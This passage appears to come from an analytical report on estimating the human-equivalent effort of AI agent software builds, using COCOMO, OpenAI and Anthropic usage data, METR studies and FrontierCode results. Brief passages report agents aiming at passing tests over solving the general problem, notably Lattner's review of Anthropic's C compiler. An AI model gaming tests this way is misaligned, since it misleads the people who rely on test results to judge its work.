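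The same record can be used to check COCOMO. Klein and colleagues report that designing and writing the kernel, without the proof, took about 2.2 person-years. They ran SLOCCount on its roughly 8,700 lines of C, using Boehm's harder setting for software closely tied to hardware, and got an estimate of 4 person-years. The basic formula for familiar work gives 1.9. Both estimates are within a factor of two of the reported effort for this conventional program written by people. The far larger gaps for gotree and Bun suggest that the kind of project matters more than the age of the formula.

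First solutions take more work than repetitions in ordinary programming too. Gotree's developers had to decide which commands biologists needed, and probably changed their minds about some of them. Someone rebuilding it can find those decisions in the documentation. The full history of an established compiler also includes decades of work on new processors, changing language standards and users' bug reports. Comparing all that work with an agent's new compiler credits the agent with discoveries that it could read about.

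Open-source histories record when people saved changes, but seldom how long they worked on them. A program developed over five years may be the work of one volunteer on weekends or of a full-time team. To convert its history into person-years, an analyst has to assume how many hours each change took, so the estimate still depends on expert judgement.

### Agents' forecasts of their own running time

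A developer can instead ask the agent for a forecast before the build starts, but that forecast may be unreliable because a model has no built-in clock. Unless the harness adds the time, the text the model receives can be the same for a three-second test as for a three-hour one. Carlini listed "time blindness" among the limits he had to design around in the compiler project, so he gave the agents a quick version of the tests. This observation comes from one build, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how large the errors usually are.

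Much of what a model has read about how long software projects take describes human teams. If an agent had forecast its runtime on gotree by giving the time a person would need, it would have overestimated by a factor of 6 to 49 in working hours. So if an agent forecasts three months for a build and finishes in two days, the forecast is weak evidence that it did three months of human work. The forecast may be a fair estimate of the time people would need, a poor estimate of the agent's own runtime, or both.

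Progress on the tests is a better guide than a forecast made at the start, and Adamczewski thinks exact specifications help agents partly because they show how much of the work is done. But the time needed isn't proportional to the share of tests passed. If an agent had passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests after 14 hours, its average rate would predict another 25 seconds for the last test, but even the best runs never passed it.

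## What agents in daily use show

AI companies keep logs of the work their own staff give to agents. These logs cover many ordinary tasks, including failures, so they largely avoid the selection bias that makes single builds hard to interpret. But nobody times a person on the same tasks, so the logs contain only estimates of how long a person would take. The staff also choose what to delegate, and their choices change from month to month.

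### Agent-workdays and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, as of mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total runtime was lower than human working time.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human workday. One agent left running for 24 hours already counts as three agent-workdays. If every researcher left a single agent running day and night, the ratio would be 3.0, even if the agents did nothing but repeat a failing test. It would be 4.2 if weekend runtime counted too, because a full week is 168 agent-hours, or 21 agent-workdays, against five human workdays. Subagents also count, according to eWeek, so one request that starts ten of them for an hour adds more than a whole agent-workday.

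The ratio is an average over the whole organisation and may not describe a typical member. If nine of ten researchers each ran one agent-workday a day and the tenth ran 22, the average would be 3.1. OpenAI's spending data suggest that use is very uneven. The median researcher by agent usage consumed more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The dollar figures use the prices that outside customers pay, which may differ greatly from what the computation costs OpenAI.

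Agent use at OpenAI rose quickly in the autumn. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), an account of OpenAI's November follow-up, gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October and a median of $2,400. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports the growth rate in its title, which fits a rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months.

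The median researcher's spending quadrupled, while average runtime rose by a factor of about 1.8. Part of the difference may come from comparing a median with an average, but agents can also use more tokens per hour, or more expensive ones. Using spending to measure research done would give a much higher growth rate than using runtime.

OpenAI also reports some measures closer to output. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the agents' share of the increase is unknown.

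### How often delegated tasks succeed

OpenAI's data on task success are more useful for judging the size of an achievement because they pair an outcome with an estimate of human time. The company used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine sessions and sort tasks by outcome and by how long a human would take. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the last six months of that period, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

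The November figures measure how often agents completed delegated tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

If the two posts count successes in the same way, their figures can be combined. In March, 13% of the longer tasks succeeded without help, and more than half of all successes needed help, so more than 26% of the longer tasks must have succeeded in total. A company that counted assisted successes could therefore have published a rate at least twice as high from the same sessions.

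The human times may be inaccurate. OpenAI's earlier *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which covers users of its Codex agent, also used an AI judge with access to transcripts, and it describes the resulting time thresholds as "directional rather than exact". If a judge consistently doubled human times, the 35% success rate for the four-to-eight-hour band would actually apply to tasks of two to four hours. A judge may also treat an agent's struggles as evidence that the task was hard and assign it a longer human time. Failures would then be concentrated in the long bands partly because they were failures.

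OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose result was uncertain. If 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 30 of those succeeded, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be easier for agents, because agents can check their own work on them.

Changes in which tasks people delegate affect the trend in success rates as well as the level. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks of training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. If those were the only two kinds of task, and 9% of them were checks, the overall success rate would be 30%. If checks grew to 39% of the tasks, it would be 46%, even if the model had not improved. OpenAI's September post lists monitoring runs among the uses that had grown notably since January, so a shift of this kind is plausible.

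The tasks within each band could instead have become harder, since OpenAI says its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. That would hide some of the models' progress. The success rate at least doubled in both bands, so the agents probably improved, but the data can't separate that improvement from better choices about which tasks to give them. Rerunning the March tasks with the October models would separate the two.

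OpenAI's data on individual Codex users require even more care, because they cover what people asked for and not whether Codex completed it. By May 2026, 25.6% of sampled users had made at least one request that the judge estimated at more than eight hours of human work. This share can grow just because people make more requests. If one request in a hundred is that large, about 10% of people who make ten requests will make a large one, compared with 26% of people who make thirty. The figure is still good evidence that many people now ask Codex for a day's work.

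### Human hours that became agent hours

Agent runtime is easily confused with human-equivalent effort, as happened in Fortune's coverage of OpenAI's September post. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that more than half of successful tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours" needed an intervention. The four to eight hours in OpenAI's post were the estimated time the tasks would take a human.

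An agent's runtime can be much shorter than the time a person would need for the same task. On MirrorCode's gotree task, each hour of runtime replaced between 6 and 49 human hours. At those rates, an agent would finish a task of four to eight human hours in about 5 to 80 minutes. Real research tasks may go more slowly, but there is no reason to assume that the agent needs as long as a person. Kahn's readers would conclude that OpenAI's agents often work for most of a day before succeeding, but the data describe how long the tasks would take a person.

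The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI defines the difficulty bands once, in brackets, and then writes of "4-8 hour tasks" without repeating whose hours they are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports the same figure correctly, describing tasks "expected to take a person four to eight hours". Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, writes of tasks lasting four to eight hours, which a reader could take either way.

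Kahn's article also opens by crediting OpenAI's agents with over three days' worth of research results per human working day, which treats 3.1 agent-workdays of runtime as output. Under the accounting identity, this would be true only if the share of work that survives, multiplied by the human hours replaced per productive agent-hour, equaled one. If half the work survived and each productive hour replaced two human hours, 24.8 agent-hours would equal 24.8 human hours. If a fifth survived and each productive hour replaced one human hour, they would equal about five human hours. Kahn quotes OpenAI's wording correctly further down in the article.

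### How long agents work before stopping

Anthropic measured runtime more directly in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, by recording how long each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted. A turn ran from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

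Those long turns had grown from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, before falling back somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool with more ambitious work and that the product improved. It thinks the later decline may have come from a doubling of the user base and from users returning to narrower work tasks after the holidays. An extreme percentile can therefore change because the users have changed, even if the agents stay the same.

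At the time, METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, about seven times the 42-minute turn. Anthropic explains that the two can't be compared, because METR's figure measures how long the tasks take humans and comes from tests without human interaction or real consequences. In practice, Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it.

Anthropic nevertheless takes the two measures together to suggest that people give agents less freedom than they could handle. The gap between 42 minutes and five hours can't support that conclusion on its own, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to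 3.3. This suggests that the agents could handle more freedom than they had been getting, at least from people who know the tool well.

The study also shows that an intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing. Newer users interrupted about 5% of turns and more experienced users about 9%, although the experienced users also more often let the agent act without approving each step. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 7% the person had enough help to continue alone, and in another 5% they had changed what they wanted. A success rate that excludes every session with an intervention will exclude some in which the agent was doing well.

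The turn data come from interactive sessions, so they don't cover builds like the C compiler, where a script started each new session. They show how long people usually let an agent work before it comes back to them, but they aren't an upper bound on how long an agent can run.

### Agent-hours at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures for the whole company, where interactive agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by six to one in August. That ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study by 华尔街见闻. With those agents included, agent-hours had already passed human hours in March.

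Anthropic's ratio for August, six to one, is almost twice OpenAI's 3.1 for the same month, but the two cover different groups. Anthropic's covers employees throughout the company and only the agents they steer, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation. The companies may also define an active agent differently, which could affect the comparison more than anything else.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that an interactive session spends about 80% of its time waiting for a person to answer. If the six agent-hours per employee hour included that waiting, only 1.2 of them would be work. If they excluded it, sessions would have been open for 30 hours for every hour an employee worked. A ratio of agent-hours to human hours means little unless we know whether it includes waiting time.

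Accounts differ on what the 80% measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes it as the share of session delays that come from waiting for a human. If delays took up half of a session, waiting for a human would take up 40% of it. Hochstein (2026), a software engineer discussing the study in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, says that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, which fits Fortin's version better. The TraceLab logs also fit Fortin's version better, because waiting for the user took up most of the session time there too.

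Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and an employee who ignores three agents to think carefully about a fourth may be making the right choice. Wilmers and colleagues see human attention as the limit on what agents can contribute. They calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write. Agent-hours beyond what people can check may therefore add little.

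Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes, among its measures, the share of AI research and development that AI performs, with more weight given to tasks that would take people longer. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises. Weighting by human working time keeps many small requests from outweighing one large project, and running an agent slowly doesn't raise its share. The measure still depends partly on Claude's own ratings of the work, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's classifier.

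### What METR found in its own transcripts

A METR researcher tried to use records of ordinary work to estimate how much human time agents save. METR had previously run a randomised experiment with developers who worked with and without AI, but such experiments become more expensive as people grow less willing to work without it. The researcher instead analysed 5,305 existing Claude Code transcripts, which seven technical staff had produced in January 2026.

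For each person and day, the calculation was

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The researcher measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. An AI judge, GPT-5, then read a shortened transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output. The judge was instructed to give no credit for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

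The factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The researcher considers these results a "soft upper bound" on the productivity increase and thinks the true increase is substantially lower.

One reason is the judge, whose time estimates typically differed from human estimates by a factor of two to three and were usually longer. The researcher had only 34 human estimates for this comparison. The judge also counted a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a later session undid the work. When several of the staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was below the calculated factor.

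Another reason is that people use agents to do things they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight code changes from one person, about three and a half were such extras, and they made up 47% of the estimated human time. Suppose an agent helps someone produce ten human hours of work in two and a half hours, a factor of four. If 4.7 of those ten hours were extras, the work that was needed would have taken 5.3 hours without AI, and the factor falls to 2.1.

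People also choose which tasks to use AI for, and spend part of the day on other things. The researcher gives the example of someone who codes with an agent for four hours, working four times as fast as without it, and spends another four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's output would have taken 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, so the overall speedup is 20 / 8 = 2.5 times.

The method may also miss some human time. If a person types a message, reads the agent's output for half an hour and then types another message, the method might count only two windows, or 20 minutes. This would make the saving look larger for people who read carefully.

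The 13-fold result came from someone who ran an average of at least 2.74 agents at once, including subagents. The others averaged between 1.07 and 1.57. The number of agents matters for the accounting identity because the factor is human hours saved per hour of a person's attention, not per agent-hour. If the heaviest user's agents ran for at least as long as that person worked with them, each agent-hour replaced at most about 13 / 2.74 = 4.7 human hours. This is a rough ceiling from one person's work, and the true number was probably lower for all the reasons above. But it is one of the few estimates of that rate that isn't based on a developer's opinion of a finished build.

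Seven people at an organisation that studies AI don't represent software engineers in general, and the models have since improved. The researcher considers the method good enough to distinguish a time-saving factor of 1 from one of 10 or 100. A claim that each agent-hour replaces 50 human hours in ordinary work would therefore need strong evidence, but a claim that it replaces two or three would not be surprising.

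### Naam's comparison with METR's horizon

The largest challenge to benchmark horizons from real-world data came in November 2026, when *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for comparable models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long.

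Naam also estimated that the best model on September 1 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An agent at either company would therefore complete a task four times out of five only if a person could finish it in about ten minutes.

Naam says the gap exists because benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

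As a rough check, METR's logistic formula can be fitted to the two success rates that The Rundown AI reports for each month, with each band represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). Two rates are enough to determine the curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
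| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI looks reasonable. But the choice of 80% matters a lot. In the table, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. At its reported doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would have grown about 3.8-fold over the same period. Progress on real tasks was therefore somewhat slower than on METR's tasks at the 50% level, and much slower at 80%.

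The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of the two, because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either band. If agents had completed 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80% horizon would double to 32 minutes. OpenAI also sorts tasks into other difficulty bands, and a curve fitted to all of them would be more stable.

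Naam records three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, may not be the ideal measure. Naam estimated his benchmark horizons from models' ECI scores instead of using METR measurements. This is a serious problem for the estimate of 26.7 hours, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable even when it tests a model directly on its earlier suite. The objection matters less for the main argument. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about a work week, a slope of 0.6 puts their 80% horizon at about eight hours, still 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

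Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model available, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, if those compare each company's internal results with the benchmark estimate for its own model. Outsiders can't easily test the suggestion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Naam criticises the company for the redactions.

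The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system, whereas benchmarks normally contain only solvable tasks. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter and the 50% horizon a third shorter, even though the agent's ability hasn't changed. If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds on only 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of Naam's gap, but we can't tell how much without knowing the true share of such requests.

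METR and OpenAI may also define human hours differently. METR's hours are for people new to a project, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. OpenAI refers only to the time a human would take. If its classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the code, a 12-minute task could take one of METR's contractors between one hour and 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then shrink to between about two and seven. The gap between maintainers and contractors may be smaller on research tasks, but this difference in units could matter as much as any difference between benchmarks and real work.

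The real gap may be larger because, as METR's transcript researcher notes, people mostly use AI where they expect it to succeed, so logs don't show how agents would do on tasks that nobody delegates. If OpenAI's staff choose tasks this way, their agents' horizon over all research work would be even shorter than 12 minutes. But the 46% and 35% figures count only unaided successes, and some of the people who stepped in would have got a good result if they had waited.

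On balance, METR's own results support Naam's general point. Its staff rejected every evaluation that models designed in its November tests, although the same generation of models can finish a week of work that a program can check. Naam credits METR with recognising this problem and trying to fix it. His data are therefore good evidence against applying a benchmark horizon to whatever a researcher delegates, but the ratio of 33 depends too much on definitions to use as a conversion rate. A rewrite like Bun's, with more than a million existing checks, is much more like METR's tasks than an ordinary day's requests at OpenAI, so a 12-minute horizon would be a poor guide to whether agents could complete it.

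## Subtracting unfinished work and human help

A human-equivalent figure usually describes a whole job done by people alone. A build earns the full figure only if the agents finished that job and nobody helped them. For any other build, a net measure is more accurate:

net effort = human time for the delivered scope − human time to repair it − human time spent on specification, tests, harness and supervision

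In an invented example, a team would need 1,000 hours to build a product, and agents deliver features that account for 800 of those hours. An engineer spends 30 hours on the specification, 90 on tests and the harness, and 60 supervising the agents, for a total of 180, and then another 120 repairing the result. The net effort is 800 − 180 − 120 = 500 hours, half the headline figure of 1,000.

The first term has to include the specification and testing that a human team would have done itself. If the estimate is for a team that receives finished tests, only the extra preparation done for the agents is subtracted.

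### Eighteen issues and their repairs

Net effort can be negative. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, gives part of the explanation, based on a review of agent work on 18 real issues (requests for a fix or a new feature).

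The issues came from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, or 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues in a basic harness, without seeing the tests that came with the human solutions. It passed all of an issue's tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR left out runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

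METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes, each for a different issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly.

The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a change mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 11 that did not pass must have needed about 48 minutes on average, so the changes that passed took a little over half as long to repair.

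An issue took a maintainer 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, so 26 minutes is a third of the original effort. The agent's apparent success therefore depends on the measure. It passed the tests 38% of the time but never met the merge standard. On the net measure, it saved about 46% of the human time, since 42 of the 78 minutes remained. That saving doesn't account for the time to write instructions or read the changes, and a maintainer facing a 48-minute repair might prefer to start again.

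These estimates are weak evidence about the exact share. METR calls them very rough, and its staff made them by comparing each change with the human solution, without asking the original authors. The 26-minute figure is based on four changes. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and an agent could fix some of the faults itself if someone pointed out the missing documentation. Each such repair would count as only a minute or two, because only human time is subtracted.

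Both times in the subtraction also need to be for the same kind of person. METR's contractors took at least five times as long as maintainers on such issues, so an issue that takes a maintainer 1.3 hours might appear in a report as 6.5 contractor hours. Subtracting 26 minutes of a maintainer's time from that would remove only 7%, although the same repair is a third of the maintainer's 1.3 hours.

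### Would maintainers accept the work in 2026?

In March, METR (2026) published a larger review, this time with maintainers as the judges. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes for 95 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score.

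Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The changes were small (the human solutions averaged about 17 lines), and METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the changes that passed the tests in August. But the agents had only one attempt, while human developers can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were unable to produce acceptable work.

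The reasons for rejection changed between models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the review, was in code quality. Untidy code that works probably takes less time to repair than code that doesn't work, so code from two models with similar rejection rates can need quite different amounts of repair.

Newer models have results on FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which test for faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns a weighted share of the remaining points. Programs check the criteria that can be automated, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the old, faulty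 code, and a language model grades qualities such as readability.

Cognition released the second version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.3% on version 1.1 to 42.8% on version 2.0, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The tasks became both larger and stricter, so these drops don't measure the effect of size alone.

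Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Accepted solutions can lose points on lesser criteria, so the share of solutions that cleared the blockers must be at least 49.1%, and it would be about 55% if accepted solutions earned 90% of the points on average. The score also covers all attempts, whereas the half in METR's March review covers only changes that had already passed the tests. Fable 5.2's result is therefore considerably better than it looks from comparing the two numbers directly.

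Spending more on the model doesn't reliably finish the remaining work. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at its maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the setting just below.

A FrontierCode score can't be converted into repair hours. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, but the solution scored zero because a blocker required the new function for the whole message. A maintainer could fix this in minutes, while another solution that scored zero might need to be rewritten.

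METR's August review includes repair times for unfinished work, but for an old model. The newer results show whether a change is acceptable, but not how long an unacceptable one would take to fix. To combine the two measures, METR suggests an experiment comparing the time agents and humans need to reach a finished change.

Some repairs also come after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 4,505 merged agent changes and confirmed that 4.5% needed a follow-up fix within 30 days. Over a shared period in the same projects, the rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for humans. If an estimate of human effort stops at the merge, it also leaves out later repairs to human work, so only the agents' excess repairs should be subtracted. But the lack of a follow-up fix doesn't prove that the code works. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nine of 30 merged changes meant to speed up programs brought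 no significant gain or slowed them down.

### What the C compiler leaves out

For a large product, the first deduction is for missing features. Like GCC, Anthropic's C compiler can build the Linux kernel, but Carlini lists several things it can't do.

Linux on ordinary PCs needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The agents' compiler produced a version larger than 60 kilobytes, over the 32-kilobyte limit, so GCC compiles that part instead. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that runs, were still buggy, so the demonstration used existing ones. The compiler also fails on some projects, and even with all optimisations on, its code is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off.

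Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits and often failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking old ones. The repair time is therefore hard to estimate from the features already present. A compiler with 95% of its intended features might need far more than 5% of the total effort to finish if the last features require a different design.

Chris Lattner, who started the compiler project LLVM, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler real progress and a "competent textbook implementation". He compares it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, before years of refinement. He found design choices that seemed to aim at passing tests instead of solving the general problem, and he doubts that the compiler will work well far beyond its test suite. Hidden tests, like MirrorCode's, would have measured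 how much of the 99% pass rate carries over to new programs.

Lattner's comparison suggests a much smaller human equivalent than GCC's decades of development. He describes a kind of team but doesn't give a number of hours. If he meant five people working full time for six months, the total would be 2.5 person-years, a tenth of the 25 that COCOMO gives for 100,000 lines. The true figure could well be higher, since few student compilers can build Linux for three families of processors. Even so, the estimate should measure how long people would take to make this compiler, with its slow output and missing parts.

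### The terms of a fair comparison

A human team asked to match the compiler should get the same job, because requiring a finished commercial product would inflate the team's hours. The team's compiler would have to build Linux for the same three processor families, but it could pass the 16-bit step to GCC, and the speed of the compiled code would not matter. The team could stop at a 99% pass rate on the same test suites.

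The human team should also have the help the agents had, including Carlini's test programs and GCC for locating faults. If METR's maintainers let human contributors revise their work after a review, a comparison should give agents the same number of rounds of revision.

Permitted tools are harder to match between the agents and a human engineer. The agents could use only Rust's standard library and had no internet access. But Lattner says the code of GCC and LLVM was clearly in the model's training data, and Claude effectively translated large parts of both into Rust. An engineer under the same rules would have only what they remembered of that code. Letting the engineer read both compilers would reduce the human time, perhaps by a lot.

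An estimate of labour saved should assume that the engineer can read public code, because a company hiring people for this job would hardly forbid it. Forbidding it makes sense for a different question, such as how well people and models work from memory. A figure in person-years is ambiguous unless its author specifies which rule applies.

### Human hours inside long builds

Carlini spent most of his effort preparing the tests and the agents' environment, which included finding good compiler test suites and writing scripts that built open-source programs. He warns that the checks must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. He also specified part of the compiler's internal design and assigned some agents to special jobs, such as removing duplicate code. Nobody can calculate the build's net effort without knowing how many hours he worked.

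The two large rewrites allow a rough calculation of supervision time. If Sumner worked on Bun 12 hours a day for all 11 days, plus three hours of planning, he spent 135 hours, or about 2% of the 6,000 he estimates for a human team. Toub's three weeks on the Copilot runtime are about 120 hours, not counting his teammates' time, compared with about 10,000 for a team of five working for a year. For both projects, uncertainty in the estimate of human-team effort affects the result far more than subtracting the known supervision time.

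Human help is not always a small deduction. Bun came with more than a million checks that people had written over the years. A team rewriting it by hand would have used them too, so they cancel out of that comparison. A project with no such suite would need someone to write one. Preparing and supervising the compiler would be 3% of a 5,000-hour human equivalent if it took 150 hours, and 20% if it took 1,000 hours.

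FrontierCode's maintainers, for example, spent more than 40 hours preparing each task, so the original 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours, about three person-years. That work included trying to cheat their own grading and writing four solutions of different quality, which an ordinary project wouldn't require. Still, for a change as small as the warning function, defining an acceptable result must have taken much longer than writing the code.

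Reports leave out human hours partly because nobody records them. Software logs tokens and timestamps automatically, but not the time a person spends thinking about a failed test while walking home. It is also unclear which hours to count. Carlini was studying how to run teams of agents, so some of his effort went into research that someone who only wanted a compiler could skip.

Companies also have little commercial reason to publish a number that makes a build look less autonomous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models helped its engineers "complete otherwise-infeasible software migrations", wording that doesn't specify how much of the work the engineers did. In everyday use, more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved a human intervention. Developers could at least report a minimum for human help by counting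 the ten-minute periods in which someone typed a message, as METR's transcript study did.

Leaving out repair time and human help can inflate the headline figure but never reduce it, because neither can be less than zero. An expert's estimate of human time, by contrast, may be too high or too low, so some of those errors could cancel out over many builds.

### Spreading the cost over many builds

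Charging all the preparation to one build can be unfair, because much of it is reusable. If tests and a harness take F hours to make and serve n builds, and each build needs another v hours of specification and supervision, the human cost per build is

F / n + v

If reusable preparation takes 300 hours and each build needs another 50 hours of help, a single build takes 350 human hours, while ten builds average 80 hours each. FrontierCode can spread preparation over many more attempts, because every model attempts each task five times at every effort setting. Ten models with three settings each would make 150 attempts at a task, so the 40 hours of preparation would come to 16 minutes per attempt.

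Carlini's project supports this argument, since he tested the whole Claude 4 model series on the same compiler task. His harness, a short loop that restarts agents, would also work for other kinds of software. The compiler tests are harder to reuse, though they could work for another C compiler.

But repeating a task doesn't replace more labour. Four attempts at one compiler give four measurements of what models can do, so it is reasonable to count a quarter of the preparation towards each. Someone who needs one working compiler saves the labour of building it only once, however many attempts are made, and still needs all of the preparation.

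Reusable parts also become obsolete. The Anthropic engineer who built the three-agent harness removed some of its components as newer models stopped needing them, so a harness meant for ten builds may be obsolete after three. In the example above, that would raise the average human effort per build from 80 hours to 150. Developers should therefore divide the hours spent on reusable parts by the number of builds they have completed, and lower each build's share as they finish more.
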